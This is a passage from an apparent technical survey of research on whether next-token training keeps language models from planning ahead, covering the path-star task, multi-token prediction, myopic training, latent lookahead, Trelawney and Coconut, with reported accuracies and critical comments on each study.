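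Bachmann and Nagarajan compare this to a search through combinations. If a model could apply any of ten operations at each of five steps, only one of the 100,000 combinations would be right, and the loss would not help find it. They argue that the time needed to learn the first step therefore grows exponentially with the length of the arm. The argument assumes that training must find the right combination with little or no guidance, so it makes the difficulty plausible but doesn't prove it for real networks.

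### Accuracies, and two repairs

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two models trained from scratch, a small transformer called GPT-Mini and a recurrent network called Mamba, and GPT-2 large, a transformer that OpenAI had already pre-trained on web text. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, then tested it on new graphs of the same shape with new labels. The table gives the percentage of paths that were entirely correct. Arm lengths include the centre. The last two columns show GPT-2 large after each of the two repairs described below.

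| Graph | Random arm | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 large | Mamba | Path hidden in training | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

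With ordinary next-token training, no model did better than picking an arm at random. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the models fitted their training examples but could not generalize the first step to new graphs.

Two further tests support the explanation. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a randomly chosen first node, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, again except on the 20-arm graphs. The models had therefore learned to follow edges whether or not the arm led to the goal. In the second test, GPT-2 large was trained to predict only the first node, and it still scored at chance, with 50.2% on two arms and 10.4% on ten. The first step is therefore hard to learn by itself, and edge-following causes the failure by leaving the model to learn it that way.

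One repair, called teacherless training, replaces each earlier path token in the model's input with a meaningless placeholder. The model still has to predict every node, but it has no previous node to look up. Trained this way, GPT-2 large solved most of the graphs with short arms. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first and worked back towards the centre, as one would expect if each node helped it find the one before. By the time it produced the first node, it must have had the whole path in its hidden states. A transformer can therefore learn this kind of look-ahead from the same graphs. The method is fragile, though. GPT-Mini managed only the smallest graph and Mamba none, because without a previous node to look up, the models usually could not fit even the training data.

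The other repair keeps ordinary teacher forcing but has the model write the path from the goal to the centre, so that the model can find each next node by following one edge from the previous node. GPT-2 large solved every graph shape, and the two smaller models solved all but the 20-arm graphs. Reversing the path removes the need to look ahead, so this result shows only that the models could follow edges and that the original writing order caused the failure.

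### Why this is different from compounding errors

On the path-star task, the model's error comes at the first choice, not from the gradual build-up of small errors that LeCun describes. GPT-Mini scored 49.8% on arms of 5 nodes and 49.1% on arms of 20 nodes. If compounding errors explained the first score, each of the four steps would have an error rate of about 16%, and accuracy on the longer arms would fall to about 4%. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave GPT-Mini the correct first node, its accuracy on the rest of the path was barely lower even on paths of length 40.

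The two failures also need different remedies. If a model has learned a good plan but sometimes makes a mistake in following it, backtracking software can correct the mistake. But on the path-star task, the model is no more likely to choose the correct arm than any other. Software could still try each arm until one reached the goal, but the software would then be doing the search instead of the model.

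Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same thing happens with ordinary writing. In one example, a hero's friend betrays him and is later revealed to have been a double agent. The author had to think of the secret before writing the betrayal. A model trained on the finished story can predict the explanation from the betrayal, so it might never learn that the author thought of the explanation first. They expect such a model to write arbitrary twists and then improvise contrived reasons for them. They did not test this, but they did test three-digit addition, where the leading digit of the answer depends on carries from the digits after it. Teacherless training needed fewer examples than ordinary training, and training on reversed answers needed fewer still.

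### Small changes that make the task learnable

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, proved that transformers can do the task in the forward direction, although the table might suggest otherwise. The proof uses RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. Frydenlund also found settings in which a model learned the task with teacher forcing, and others in which an encoder-only transformer solved it consistently. In an encoder-only transformer, each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. Training on several copies of the same graph with different goals helped.

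That left open whether a standard language model, which sees only earlier tokens, could learn the task. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small eight-layer transformers on 100 million graphs, constantly supplying new ones so that the models could not memorise a fixed set. With this change alone, the models still failed on a graph with two arms and only nine nodes.

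Several small changes did help. The simplest was to let the goal be any node on the arm. In the example above, the goal could then be 17 or 62 as well as 8. If the goal is 17, it is itself the first step. If it is 62, the model needs one backward lookup to find the first step, and if it is 8, it needs two. The model can learn the easier cases first and build up to the hard one. Training on arms of different lengths worked for the same reason. So did training on certain branching trees and then testing on path-stars, even though training on path-stars themselves had failed.

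With varied goals or lengths, the model can still predict all the later nodes by following edges, and teacher forcing is unchanged. Bachmann and Nagarajan were right that removing the shortcut can fix the failure, but Frydenlund showed that this is not the only fix. Both sets of results make sense if the model can learn the first step only when something in training breaks it into smaller parts. Teacherless training does this through the later nodes, because a model that cannot look up the previous node has to find each one by working back from the goal. Varied goals do it by changing which node the question asks the model to reach.

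Other results suggest that much of the difficulty is not specific to planning. In one experiment, Frydenlund had the models write out the two ends of every arm (17 with 8, 91 with 33 and so on) before giving the path. They learned to list the right nodes but could not pair them up, and only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. Pairing 17 with 8 requires following the chain of edges between them without writing down the steps, but it involves no choice. Frydenlund therefore asks whether the task is a planning problem at all. It does require planning in the sense used here, because the model has to choose the first node to reach the last. But the models fail because they have not learned to follow such a chain without writing down the steps, and the same weakness would affect tasks that involve no goal.

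Part of the difficulty comes from shuffling the edges. A transformer whose tokens can attend only to earlier tokens needs one procedure when an edge comes before the next edge of its arm and another when it comes after. When Frydenlund kept each arm's edges in order but still mixed them with edges from other arms, models could learn the task on small graphs.

Still, every method failed as the arms became longer or more numerous. When Frydenlund tried varied goals under conditions close to the original experiment, with a fixed set of training graphs, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. Frydenlund nevertheless concludes that the case against next-token training is unfounded or at least very limited. The evidence supports only the weaker claim, that the case is very limited. Next-token training can teach the look-ahead this task needs, but so far only on small graphs and with training data that makes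 it easier to learn.

### Graphs the model has memorised

In all these experiments the model reads a new graph in each prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) instead had the model memorise one very large path-star graph. Some training examples were single edges, written as a node followed by a neighbour, and together they covered the whole graph. For 75% of the arms, other examples gave the node at the end of the arm, followed by the full path from the centre. The test was to write the full paths for the remaining arms, which the model had seen only as separate edges.

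Ordinary next-token training succeeded here, on graphs of up to about 50,000 nodes. A random guess among 10,000 arms is right 0.01% of the time, but in the best cases both a transformer and Mamba reached 100% accuracy on unseen arms. The models succeeded even when the path examples trained them to predict only the first node. GPT-2 large had performed at chance on that same exercise with two arms.

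The researchers looked for where the original explanation breaks down. One possibility was that the edge-following trick is harder to learn from memory, which would give the model time to learn the backward chain from the later nodes. If so, it should have learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as in teacherless training, but it learned them in no particular order. Its success with the first node alone suggested instead that predicting this node is not hard when the graph is in memory.

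The task is easier because of how the model stores the graph. A language model represents each token by a vector called an embedding, which training adjusts. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the embeddings of nodes on the same arm had moved close together. The model can therefore find the first step towards a goal by comparing the goal's embedding with those of the centre's neighbours and picking the best match, instead of following a chain of lookups. When they froze the embeddings so that this arrangement could not form, the models failed.

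The arrangement also appeared when the model trained only on single edges, which bears directly on whether next-token training teaches only local consistency. Each example was two tokens long and contained no information about where an arm ends, but the model combined them into a map that showed which distant nodes were on the same arm. A little further training on first steps then gave high accuracy on unseen arms.

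As the paper's title says, nobody fully understands why this happens. A table of each node's neighbours would fit the edges as well as the map does, and on very small graphs training can find such a table in two steps, while the map takes about a hundred. On large graphs, the result held only when the model was trained on each edge in both directions. Accuracy was lower, though still above chance, on graphs that branch at every node. The researchers used small and medium-sized models, and they note that attempts to get language models to combine several remembered facts without written reasoning have had mixed results. Still, the contrast suggests that a model may be better at looking ahead through facts it has learned well, such as which words rhyme, than through a graph it has just read.

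### Tasks with many right answers

A path-star question has one right answer, but many requests, such as for a joke or a new exam question, have more than one. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces four simple tasks with many right answers. The model trains on examples of a pattern and then has to produce new ones. Its score is the share of its outputs that fit the pattern, do not appear in the training data and do not repeat one another.

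The simplest task resembles writing a pun. In the joke "What shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", the answer comes last, but the writer had to think of it first to connect spies with shoes. In the task, there are 5 parents with 500 children each, and the model has to write two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. The efficient way is to choose the parent first and then write two of its children, which requires learning only 2,500 links between children and parents.

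Nagarajan and colleagues argue that teacher forcing discourages the model from learning this method. With both children already in the input, the parent is trivial to predict, so training on the last token doesn't encourage the model to choose a parent in advance. The model then has to learn directly which child can follow which. There are about 1.25 million such pairs, and the 50,000 training examples cover at most 4% of them.

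In another task, the model has to find triangles (three nodes all connected to one another) in a 999-node graph it has memorised. In the remaining two, it writes a scrambled list of edges that would form a circle or a line of nine nodes if put in order. A list counts as new only if its scrambling is new. No reordering of the tokens would help in these three tasks, unlike in the path-star task.

Adding teacherless training to the ordinary loss raised the scores of Gemma, a Google model with two billion weights, on all four tasks, and nearly fivefold on the sibling and triangle tasks. The researchers had chosen the learning rate to suit ordinary next-token training, so the comparison did not favour the new method. In models of about 90 million weights, teacherless training brought little or no gain. But a diffusion model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills it in over many rounds,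 scored up to five times as high as a transformer of similar size. This comparison isolates the effect of training less well, because a diffusion model also generates text differently.

The next-token models usually lost points for copying training examples. Their outputs often fitted the pattern, so the models could make the end of a sequence agree with its beginning, but they lacked a way to come up with new combinations. Nagarajan and colleagues describe this as inefficient use of data and expect the gap to close as the training set grows, but they regard the path-star failure as nearly complete.

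If next-token training fails because the model must choose the parent in advance, writing the parent first should fix it. When the researchers tried this, next-token training improved but still scored well below teacherless training in the original order. Teacherless training with the parent first did best of all. Part of teacherless training's advantage must therefore come from something other than look-ahead. The researchers ruled out one possible reason, that it merely prevents the model from memorising, by showing that the model could still reproduce its training data perfectly when prompted in the right way.

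Arnon and colleagues found that a transformer can't privately pick an ending at random and write towards it. In a related experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues put a string of random letters before each training example and gave the model new strings during testing. The outputs were then varied and often new, even when the model always chose its most probable token. They suggest that the string lets the model settle on one idea at the start, instead of keeping many open and choosing among them token by token. They do not know why strings with no connection to the examples would help.

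Aditi Raghunathan, one of the paper's authors, made a stronger version of the claim in *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The talk's abstract calls standard autoregression "fundamentally myopic" and states that next-token learning fails to plan on these tasks. The paper's results are more moderate, since its next-token models did learn the tasks, though poorly, and the results depended on the size of the training set. On a more natural task, summarizing news articles, teacherless training made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied at a given quality, and on one of the two collections of articles the difference was not always noticeable.

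### From small tasks to models trained on varied text

The path-star results establish beyond reasonable doubt that training can fail to teach a transformer the look-ahead needed for the lowest loss, even when the transformer is capable of it. Experiments on large models trained on web text could not have shown this as clearly, because nobody could say what such a model had seen before or how well it could do by guessing.

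The failure's implications for other tasks are less clear. Frydenlund's experiments contradict the claim by Nagarajan and colleagues that failure on a minimal task guarantees failure on more complex ones, which is their reason for considering small tasks most informative when models fail. Models failed when they trained only on bare path-stars but solved small path-stars after training on more complicated trees. The task's simplicity was partly what made it hard, because every example had the same shape and the same distance to the goal, so the model had no easier cases to learn from.

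Ordinary text is far more varied. Writers reach some goals in the next sentence and others only over a whole book. Some texts give the ending first, such as a newspaper report that opens with the result of a match and then describes the play. This variety could help a language model as varied goals helped Frydenlund's small transformers. Nobody has shown that it does, and GPT-2 large still failed after pre-training on web text. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that they did not test very large models and do not know whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

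These tasks also don't let the model work out the answer in writing first, as people and many deployed models do. Frydenlund found that models easily learned to write the arm backwards from the goal and then copy it out in the right order. The path-star failure is therefore a failure to plan in hidden states. A model that writes out its reasoning could avoid it, provided it has learned to start from the goal.

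## What changes when the training signal from later tokens is removed or strengthened

The path-star models learned almost nothing about the first step from the later nodes of each path, but ordinary training does let later tokens influence earlier positions through attention. In the text "The capital of France is Paris", the model computes a hidden state at "France" and uses it to predict "is". One position later, it reads that state again while predicting "Paris", and that prediction improves if the state already contains something about Paris. The optimiser traces each token's loss back through every calculation that fed into it, so the loss on "Paris" also changes how the model processes "France".

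For each weight, this tracing produces a gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so the total gradient is a sum over pairs of positions:

total gradient = Σ over all i ≤ j of (gradient of the loss at position j, through the weights' use at position i)

The terms with i = j train each position to make its own prediction, and the terms with i < j train it to be useful later. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) studies how much the terms with i < j matter.

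An earlier hidden state might help a later prediction for two reasons. In pre-caching, the model computes something that is useless at the current position because it will help later. For example, it might work out "Paris" while predicting "is". In the breadcrumbs explanation, whatever the model computes for the current prediction also happens to help later. For example, if it represents France as a country in order to predict "is", that information also helps it predict "Paris".

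### Cutting the signal

Wu and colleagues trained transformers without the i < j terms, which they call myopic training. Later positions could still read earlier hidden states, but their losses could no longer change how the model computed those states. Any information in those states that helped later predictions therefore had to be a breadcrumb. The myopia gap is the increase in loss under myopic training, so it measures how much pre-caching lowers the loss.

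The first experiment used a task that requires a model to prepare for later tokens. The model reads a series of random numbers, each with a coin flip. On tails, it only has to repeat the current number. On heads, it has to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers. A small network has trouble computing ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and store it. Models trained the ordinary way learned to do this even when heads came up only 1% of the time, so that about 90% of the stored sines were never needed. The ordinary models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, while the myopic models, trained without the signal from later tokens, had losses between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26.

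The result was very different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a model that could not read earlier positions. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier text. In a further test, a new model read the ordinary model's stored hidden states and was trained only to predict the current token. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model lost very little accuracy on the current token by preparing for later ones.

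The gap was larger for bigger models, growing steadily across the Pythia family from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. But these models started from checkpoints that had already been pre-trained normally, so the gap may reflect both the benefit of pre-caching and the difficulty of relearning. The 64-token passages were also too short to show preparation over longer distances.

Multiplication showed pre-caching more clearly. Wu and colleagues padded the numbers with extra zeros, which are so easy to predict that the model can use those positions for other computation. The padding helped the ordinary model, but the myopic model's accuracy on five-digit by five-digit problems fell from 39% to 5%, because its training didn't reward using the extra positions and it had more text to search through.

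None of this measures planning directly. A myopic model can still estimate the fruit before choosing between "a" and "an", and that estimate then serves as a breadcrumb for predicting the fruit itself. Myopic training therefore permits look-ahead when it helps predict the next token. And a model that stores a sine for later use is preparing for a later prediction, but it isn't choosing tokens to bring about a later outcome. The GPT-2 result does show that a model of that size can predict short passages almost as well without compromising its current prediction to prepare for later ones.

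### Predicting several tokens from one position

A developer can strengthen the signal from later tokens by training the model to predict them without seeing the tokens in between. Teacherless training did this on the path-star task.

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, did this at scale. In their models, most of the network is shared, and several small output sections, called heads, sit on top of it. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on. With n heads, the loss is

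Loss = −Σ over t of [log p₁(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + log p₂(xₜ₊₂ | x₁, …, xₜ) + … + log pₙ(xₜ₊ₙ | x₁, …, xₜ)]

In the earlier example of four fruit sentences, the second head would have to give "pear" 40% and "apple" 30% straight after "She ate", without seeing the article. The shared network would then have to represent the likely fruits at that point, which it also needs to do to choose between "a" and "an". The heads work independently, so sampling from both could produce "an pear". Normal generation uses only the first head.

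A model that scores better after such a change may have learned to look ahead in a way that ordinary training fails to teach, it may be doing more computation per answer, or the extra loss may have made it easier to find a solution that ordinary training would eventually reach. Gloeckle and colleagues largely ruled out extra computation by removing one shared layer for every head they added, which kept the number of weights equal across the models they compared.

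Multi-token prediction brought its clearest gains in programming. Among models with 7 billion weights trained on 200 billion tokens of code, predicting four tokens instead of one raised the share of short Python exercises solved at the first attempt from 30.0% to 33.8% on MBPP and from 22.8% to 24.0% on HumanEval. With eight tokens, the HumanEval score dropped to 20.0%. At 13 billion weights, multi-token models solved 17% more MBPP problems than next-token models, but the smallest multi-token models did worse than their next-token counterparts.

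The biggest improvement came when the model read single bytes instead of tokens. Predicting the next eight bytes, rather than just the next one, raised its MBPP score from 19.3% to 32.3%. The next byte of a half-written word is usually obvious, so this result supports the suspicion that most of the training signal in one-step prediction comes from routine choices. However, eight bytes of this data are only about three tokens, which is very short compared with a program.

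Other language tasks benefited less. Multi-token training did not improve scores on multiple-choice tests, and predicting four tokens slightly lowered them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two-token model scored higher than the next-token model after 200 billion training tokens but lower after 500 billion.

One small experiment suggests that multi-token prediction helps partly by making learning easier. Gloeckle and colleagues trained models on children's stories and tested whether they could complete an invented two-token name that had already appeared. Very small models trained on next-token prediction hardly learned to do this, while models of the same size trained to predict two tokens at once did. The difference disappeared at about 100 million weights, so next-token training can evidently teach the skill, but it needs a larger model.

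### When looking further ahead costs local consistency

Multi-token training can also make individual steps worse. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens, using two routes, A → C → E and B → D → E. A simple model trained to predict one step at a time learned only the connections it had seen. When it was also trained to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a connection from A to D that was not in the data. C and D both lead to E, so training the model to predict E from A strengthened the connections from A to both.

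They then trained small transformers to find routes through graphs of 100 nodes. On a random graph, the next-token model put 99.5% of its probability on legal moves and the four-token model 98.5%. If moves were sampled from these probabilities and errors were independent, a 20-move route would be entirely legal about 90% of the time for the next-token model and 74% for the four-token model.

Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a loss that pulls the model's prediction of a future hidden state towards the state it computes after reading the intervening tokens. This brought legal moves back up to 99.0%. The problem did not appear in complete taxi routes through Manhattan, where 99.3% were valid with next-token training, 99.7% with ordinary four-token training, and 99.8% with the corrected eight-token version. After random forced detours, the corrected version reached its destination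 legally 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.2% for next-token training. All of these tests concern navigation, where the rules are explicit, and an illegal shortcut would be harder to define in an essay.

### Whether the two kinds of training produce different plans

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the hidden states of small models trained with each loss contain about the future, which test scores do not show. They used a separate network to compress sets of hidden states into a limited number of codes, then counted which codes occurred together. From these counts they calculated mutual information, or how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. If the code for the prompt is informative about the hidden state behind the tenth generated token, the model's processing of the prompt is related to what it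 will do ten tokens later.

How far ahead this relation extended depended mainly on the task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value by the tenth token after the first. On a path-finding task, it stayed high throughout the path. For short paths, the prompt was more informative about the second intermediate node than about the first, which is consistent with the models working backwards from the goal.

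Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested whether the models kept track of alternatives. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy. On problems the model solved, they measured how informative the prompt's hidden states were about the correct path it did not take, relative to the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the hidden states represented the unused correct path better.

| | Next-token training | Multi-token training |
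|---|---|---|
| Short paths: accuracy | 92% | 88% |
| Short paths: ratio | 7.60 | 6.29 |
| Long paths: accuracy | 60% | 85% |
| Long paths: ratio | 1.45 | 1.82 |

Multi-token training helped on long paths but not on short ones, and the paper reports no consistent difference between the next-token and multi-token losses. The next-token model scored 60% on long paths, but it may have done so with little look-ahead. If all three paths leave the start node, as they seem to in the paper's example, following one at random would be right 67% of the time.

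Mutual information is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem. The prompt contains the whole graph, and the later hidden states also depend on that graph, so the prompt and those states would be related even if the model did no planning while reading. The comparison with the decoy is stronger evidence because the decoy is also in the prompt. But it shows only that the model distinguishes correct paths from incorrect ones, not that it uses this distinction to choose its first step. Testing that would require changing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes.

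### Predicting a summary of the rest of the text

Each added head extends the horizon by only one token. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead gave the model a single extra head that predicts a summary of the later text, while the main head still predicts the next token. The simplest summary is an unordered list of the tokens that will appear.

On path-star graphs with two arms, training the model to predict the unordered list solved arms of both six and eight nodes. Multi-token training with four extra heads scored 97% on six-node arms but 48% on eight-node arms, where the heads could not predict far enough ahead. Next-token training scored 45% on the eight-node arms, which is about chance. The unordered list does not show which node comes first, but to predict it from the start of the path, the model has to find out which nodes lie on the goal's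 arm.

A list of words is a poor summary when much of the later text is unrelated to the present. Mahajan and colleagues showed this with sequences made of several unrelated groups of siblings, each followed by its parent. The list sped up learning when there were few groups but stopped helping when there were more than six. Their main method therefore uses a learned summary, the hidden state of a second language model trained to read text from right to left. They train the forward model's extra head to reproduce this hidden state. The backward model keeps whatever helps it predict the preceding token, so its hidden state tends to omit unrelated later material. With these summaries, the forward model learned faster for every number of groups tested.

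They then pre-trained models with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens of general text, code and mathematics. The ARC scores below are the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the other scores are the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

| Benchmark | Next token | Multi-token | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
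| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 53.1 | 55.2 | 55.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

The learned summary matched or beat multi-token prediction on every task, but it did not consistently beat plain next-token training. On mathematics, where planning should matter most, it scored slightly below next-token training on GSM8K, and its gain on MATH was smaller than the measurement error. Its largest gains were on HumanEval+, where ordinary multi-token prediction did just as well, and on easy science questions, which require little planning. In models with 3 billion weights, DeepSeek's variant of multi-token prediction came out ahead on most tasks.

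Training the backward model also roughly doubles the total computation, which further complicates the comparison. Mahajan and colleagues defend this by arguing that computation is now easier to get than good text, but they did not test next-token training with twice the computation. They also found that a more distant target is not better in itself. When the extra head had to predict a single token chosen at random from the next 32, the GSM8K score fell to 59.8%, well below ordinary multi-token prediction.

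### Thinking ahead in hidden states before each choice

The methods so far change only training. In *latent lookahead*, the model also does extra computation while it generates. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a Sudoku in which the first blank could be 1 or 3, but a later blank in the same row can only be 3. A solver who looks at the later blank first knows the earlier one must be 1, but a next-token model has to fill in the first blank straight away.

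Before writing a token, their model feeds its hidden state back in as an extra input and repeats this a set number of times. Training requires the first of these extra states to predict the next token, the second to predict the token after that, and so on. The extra states can all attend to one another, so the prediction for the third token can change the prediction for the first. The model then writes its next token, and it does not have to write the others it predicted.

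The table gives accuracies for two-layer transformers trained from scratch. The middle column is a control in which the model gets the same number of extra positions, filled with meaningless pause tokens, but isn't trained to predict anything at those positions.

| Task | Next token | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
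| ProsQA (which of two nodes can be reached) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| 7×7 mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

Extra computation explains part of the gain on small Sudokus, since adding pause tokens also helps. When Noci and colleagues kept the repeated passes but trained only the final state, the model still beat next-token training, though not the full method. An ordinary transformer with 32 layers also fell short, solving only 80% of the small Sudokus. Training the extra states on later tokens therefore helps beyond the added computation. The gain on mazes was small, at six more out of 200.

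The benefit nearly vanished when Noci and colleagues applied the method to pre-trained language models. On GSM8K, the best setting raised a model with a billion weights from 38.0% to 39.0% and a model half that size from 46.3% to 47.0%. The smaller model's Sudoku score did not improve. Noci and colleagues suggest that pre-trained models may already have learned some look-ahead, which would leave less to add. Another possible explanation is that brief fine-tuning can't teach a model a new way of computing. The Sudoku result favours this second explanation, because the model solved only 11% of the puzzles and so had plenty of room to improve.

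### Putting the ending into the training text

A developer can also rewrite the training data and leave the model and the loss almost unchanged. Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, use a method called Trelawney, which copies a piece of later text to an earlier point and encloses it between two special markers. Half the training examples stay as they were, so the model also learns to write without the markers.

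For the path 40, 17, 62, 8, a modified example might read 40, then 62 between markers, then 17, 62, 8. The model must now predict 62 before 17 appears, so it cannot look up 62 from 17. It can instead find 62 by going back one step from the goal, 8, and then find 17 by going back one step from 62. The inserted node splits the difficult chain into easy steps, much as varied goals did in Frydenlund's experiments.

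Thankaraj and colleagues fine-tuned the billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, Meta's pre-trained model. With ordinary training it scored at chance, including 5% on graphs with 20 arms of five nodes. With Trelawney it solved all the graphs with five-node arms, even when it wrote the path without first writing an inserted node. Training on information about later nodes had changed what the model could compute in its hidden states. On graphs with two arms of ten nodes, accuracy stayed at 50% when the model wrote the path directly, but rose to 91% when it first wrote an intermediate goal of its own.

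The gains were smaller on a task that involves many steps of a standard graph algorithm. On the largest graphs, with 15 nodes, accuracy rose from 27% to 48% with direct writing and to 51% with a self-written goal. For children's stories, the method helped only when someone supplied the goal. GPT-4, acting as judge, compared stories written towards a stated later sentence with those of an ordinary model that got its instructions through examples in the prompt, and preferred the former 77% of the time. When both models simply continued a story, GPT-4 preferred the Trelawney version only 40% of the time. The paper presents this as no harm to ordinary writing, but the confidence interval, from 36% to 45%, is below 50%.

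In the same paper, a Llama model with 3 billion weights perfectly solved path-star graphs with two or five arms of five nodes each after ordinary next-token training. GPT-2 large had scored at chance on both shapes after training on the same number of examples. The Llama model still did no better than guessing on graphs with 20 arms or with arms of ten nodes. Size is the most likely reason it did better than GPT-2 large, since a Llama model with 1 billion weights failed on all of these graphs. Thankaraj and colleagues speculate that pre-caching improves with scale, as Wu and colleagues had observed, but they tested only one model as large as 3 billion weights.

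## The Coconut experiment: a value function read from answer probabilities

In latent lookahead, each extra hidden state is trained to predict a particular later token. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", also feeds hidden states back into the model but gives them no such target. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta introduced the method in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (December 2024, revised November 2025). They reported that a model trained this way explores several routes through a problem at once, and that its answer probabilities can be read as an "implicit value function". If they are right, training on worked solutions taught the model to estimate where each possible step leads, in addition to a policy for choosing the next step.

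### Replacing written steps with hidden states

A model that reasons in writing has to pick a token before it moves to the next position. Coconut skips this choice. Between two markers that open and close the latent mode, the model uses the final hidden state at one position, which Hao and colleagues call a continuous thought, directly as the input for the next. Like LeCun, they object that a model uses about as much computation on easy words as on the few that require difficult planning.

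There are no examples of continuous thoughts for a model to copy, so training starts from written solutions and gradually removes them. In stage 0 the model learns from the question, the full written solution and the answer. In stage 1 a continuous thought replaces the first written step, in stage 2 two thoughts replace the first two steps, and so on until only thoughts remain between the question and the answer. With one thought per step, the loss at stage k is

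Loss = −log p(step k+1, step k+2, …, answer | question, k thoughts)

The loss covers only the remaining words. The optimiser traces it back through the thoughts, just as it traces the loss on "Paris" back to "France", so each thought comes to hold whatever helps predict the rest of the solution. It need not be a compressed copy of the step it replaced. Training is slow because each thought depends on the one before it, so the model has to compute them one after another.

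### ProsQA

Hao and colleagues tested the method on ProsQA, which the latent lookahead experiments later borrowed. They designed it because the wrong branches in an older test, ProntoQA, were too small to require much planning. Each question lists statements about invented categories and asks which of two categories someone belongs to. One of their examples asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. These are the statements that can be reached from Tom, with an arrow for "is a":

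- Tom → terpus, dumpus
- terpus → fompus, gerpus, brimpus, lorpus
- gerpus → brimpus, lorpus
- fompus → yerpus
- brimpus → lempus

The written solution is "Tom is a terpus. Every terpus is a brimpus. Every brimpus is a lempus." The question mixes these statements with others about Alex and Davis, some of which lead to scrompus, the wrong answer. An average problem has 23 people and categories, 36 statements and a shortest solution of 3.8 steps. No chain of statements leads from the person in the question to the wrong answer. A random guess between the two answers is right half the time.

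As in the path-star task, a solver can work backwards. Going back from lempus leads to brimpus, then terpus and gerpus, then Tom, while going back from scrompus leads only to Alex and Davis. Unlike the path-star task, ProsQA names two possible endings in the question, so the model also has to find out which one is the goal.

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained GPT-2. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) repeated the training with the 124-million-weight version and gives the number of training problems as 17,886.

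### Interrupting the model to read its probabilities

Training at stage k teaches the model to continue in words after k thoughts, so an experimenter can stop it there, insert the closing marker and look at the probabilities for the next written step. Biddulph (2025), in *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs*, points out that developers can keep mixing in examples from earlier stages so the model keeps this ability.

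Every step after the first has the form "Every X is a Y". After one thought, which stands in for a sentence such as "Tom is a terpus", X should be a category one step from the person, and after two thoughts it should be two steps away. A category's name usually takes several tokens, so the experimenters calculate its probability by multiplying together the probability of each token given the ones before it. If "lempus" took three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.35, 0.95 and 0.99, the probability of the category would be 0.33.

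The paper's main case is a problem about Alex. A model that reasoned in writing reached a dead end and made up a rule, "Every yumpus is a rempus". Coconut also failed when it switched to words after one thought, but it found the answer after two. After one thought, the most probable category was lempus, at 0.33. After two, it was rorpus, at 0.87, although rorpus comes under grimpus, not lempus. A solver that committed to the most probable first step would have continued from lempus and missed rorpus.

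Hao and colleagues interpret this as breadth-first search, which examines everything one step away, then everything two steps away, instead of following a single route to its end. They treat each probability as a value, the model's estimate of a category's potential to lead to the correct answer.

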